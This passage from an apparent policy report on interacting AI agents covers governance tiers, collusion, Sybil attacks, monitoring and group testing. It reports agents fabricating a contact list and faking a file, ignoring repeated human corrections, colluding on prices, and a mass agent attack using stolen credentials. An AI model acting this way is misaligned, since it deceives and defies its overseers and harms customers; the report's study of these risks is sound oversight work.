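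Whether low failure rates for single agents justify a low risk rating for thousands of them depends on how independent the failures are. Developers could test this directly by placing many copies of an agent in a realistic shared repository and varying what the copies find there.

### Who can act when agents have different owners

Single-agent and group-level measures both need someone with the authority to install them. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute describe three tiers of governance and set out which controls are available in each.

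| Who governs the agents | Example | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One organisation | Coding agents on a private codebase | Inspect or stop any agent, require structured messages, mix models, restore an earlier state |
| Several organisations under shared rules | A buyer's agent negotiating with a supplier's | Set entry tests, share identity systems and monitoring data, suspend activity that looks suspicious |
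| No central authority | An agent dealing with strangers on the web | Restrict one's own agent, or deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards |

Agents may ignore corrections even from people who control all of them. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had existed and been corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. A single owner can at least restore the shared files to an earlier state. If several companies each owned some of the agents, they would first have to agree on when the error began.

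Reid and colleagues compare shared rules for agents to those in aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within a common framework. An equivalent for agents would need agreement on testing, disclosure and disputes, as well as common technical systems.

Collusion is hard for such an agreement to address because the agents' owners may profit from it. A company wants to stop its agents from spreading a virus among themselves, but it has much less reason to investigate an agent that helps keep prices high, since its customers bear the cost. Reid and colleagues suggest pooling monitoring data to look for synchronised price changes and halting trade when they appear. This could help, but it could also flag honest sellers, who raise their prices together when a common supplier does. The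 data would also need to go to a neutral operator, because sellers collude more easily when they can see each other's prices more clearly.

Open environments are even harder to protect, partly because one agent can pose as many. In this kind of attack, called a Sybil attack, an agent might create four accounts that vouch for each other. Proof of personhood would limit each human to one basic credential, and other systems could link all the agents that act for the same person or company. But little of this infrastructure is in wide use, and agents could try to manipulate it. A company can protect itself by giving its own agent few tools and narrow goals, but this makes the agent less useful and doesn't restrict anyone else's agents.

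Agents with different owners are the hardest case. Nobody can test the whole group in advance, each owner sees only part of the record, and the owners may want different things. An owner may also replace its agent's model without telling the others, so even a successful joint test could soon be out of date.

Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation and agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. They also point out that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last, such as reasoning in readable language, which investigators relied on to understand the Hugging Face attack.

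### Rules and official standards

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists colluding with other AI systems, and miscoordination or conflict with them, among the tendencies that can make a model a source of systemic risk. Developers sign the code voluntarily, as one way of showing that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers the code and a Californian law on transparency in frontier AI. However, a developer can't tell from the code's list of tendencies how many agents to test together or what result would be acceptable. A regulator would have trouble specifying this while there is no established method for evaluating groups of agents.

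Other official documents mostly describe the problem. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their study doesn't commit the Australian government to anything. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, which found that interactions between agents create additional risks.

Kahn argues for a regulator that can investigate incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and compel companies to hand over evidence. He notes that OpenAI limited the scope of the outside investigation into that attack and had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. Such a regulator would be even more useful when the agents belong to several companies. At a G20 meeting in September, however, the United States reportedly sought support for principles that discourage governments from creating new AI regulators.

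### Whether to start with group tests or ordinary security

Both Anderson and Reid et al. argue for testing groups of agents before deployment. Anderson argues that single-agent tests might reveal the same bad behaviour, but can't show how a group would develop or what it could do. Reid et al. argue that examining agents separately can't reveal failures that occur between them. Anthropic shares part of this concern and warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to unwanted results.

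One of Anthropic's own findings weakens the case for testing capabilities in groups. Anderson reports that coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents using the same number of tokens, but argues that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination. A hundred agents working for one hour may do no more work than one agent working for a hundred hours, but they leave defenders only an hour to respond. Agents can also tell each other which flaws to look for and combine their discoveries. A test that counts vulnerabilities per token would miss both advantages, so a group test should also measure speed and whether the agents complete an attack.

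Cybersecurity experts cited by Kahn recommend ordinary security measures, treating agents like employees who might go rogue, with strict permissions and real-time network monitoring. Kahn finds this advice sensible and doubts that reading agents' reasoning is a good substitute, because Greenblatt's AI investigators made errors with the Hugging Face records. But reconstructing what more than a thousand agents did over several days is much harder than noticing that one of them is using stolen credentials. The errors are therefore stronger evidence against trusting AI to investigate incidents than against using it to raise alarms.

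OpenAI puts more weight on better-behaved models. Besides the test based on the July attack, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests, such as requests to help commit fraud, more safely when it acts as an agent. The strongest reason for this approach is that a model keeps its good behaviour wherever it is used, including in markets where the developer controls nothing else. The weakness is that an improvement in one model can disappear in a later one, as the Claude models' record on price-fixing shows.

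The security experts have the better argument about the July incidents. Isolation works whatever the agents' goals, and developers can install it without waiting for new methods of testing groups of agents. Network monitoring also works on groups to some extent, because it covers traffic from every agent. But access controls would still let a seller set its own price, or let a sub-agent ignore an ethical concern that nobody assigned to it. Someone has to run the agents together to find those failures before they affect customers or patients.

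A model's developer often can't be the one who tests for risks from interacting agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that systemic risks always depend on the domain, and explores scenarios such as trading agents in an electricity grid that copy each other and destabilise the market. A developer can test whether its model tends to copy other agents, but only the grid's operator knows which agents are connected and how much sudden change in demand the grid can handle.
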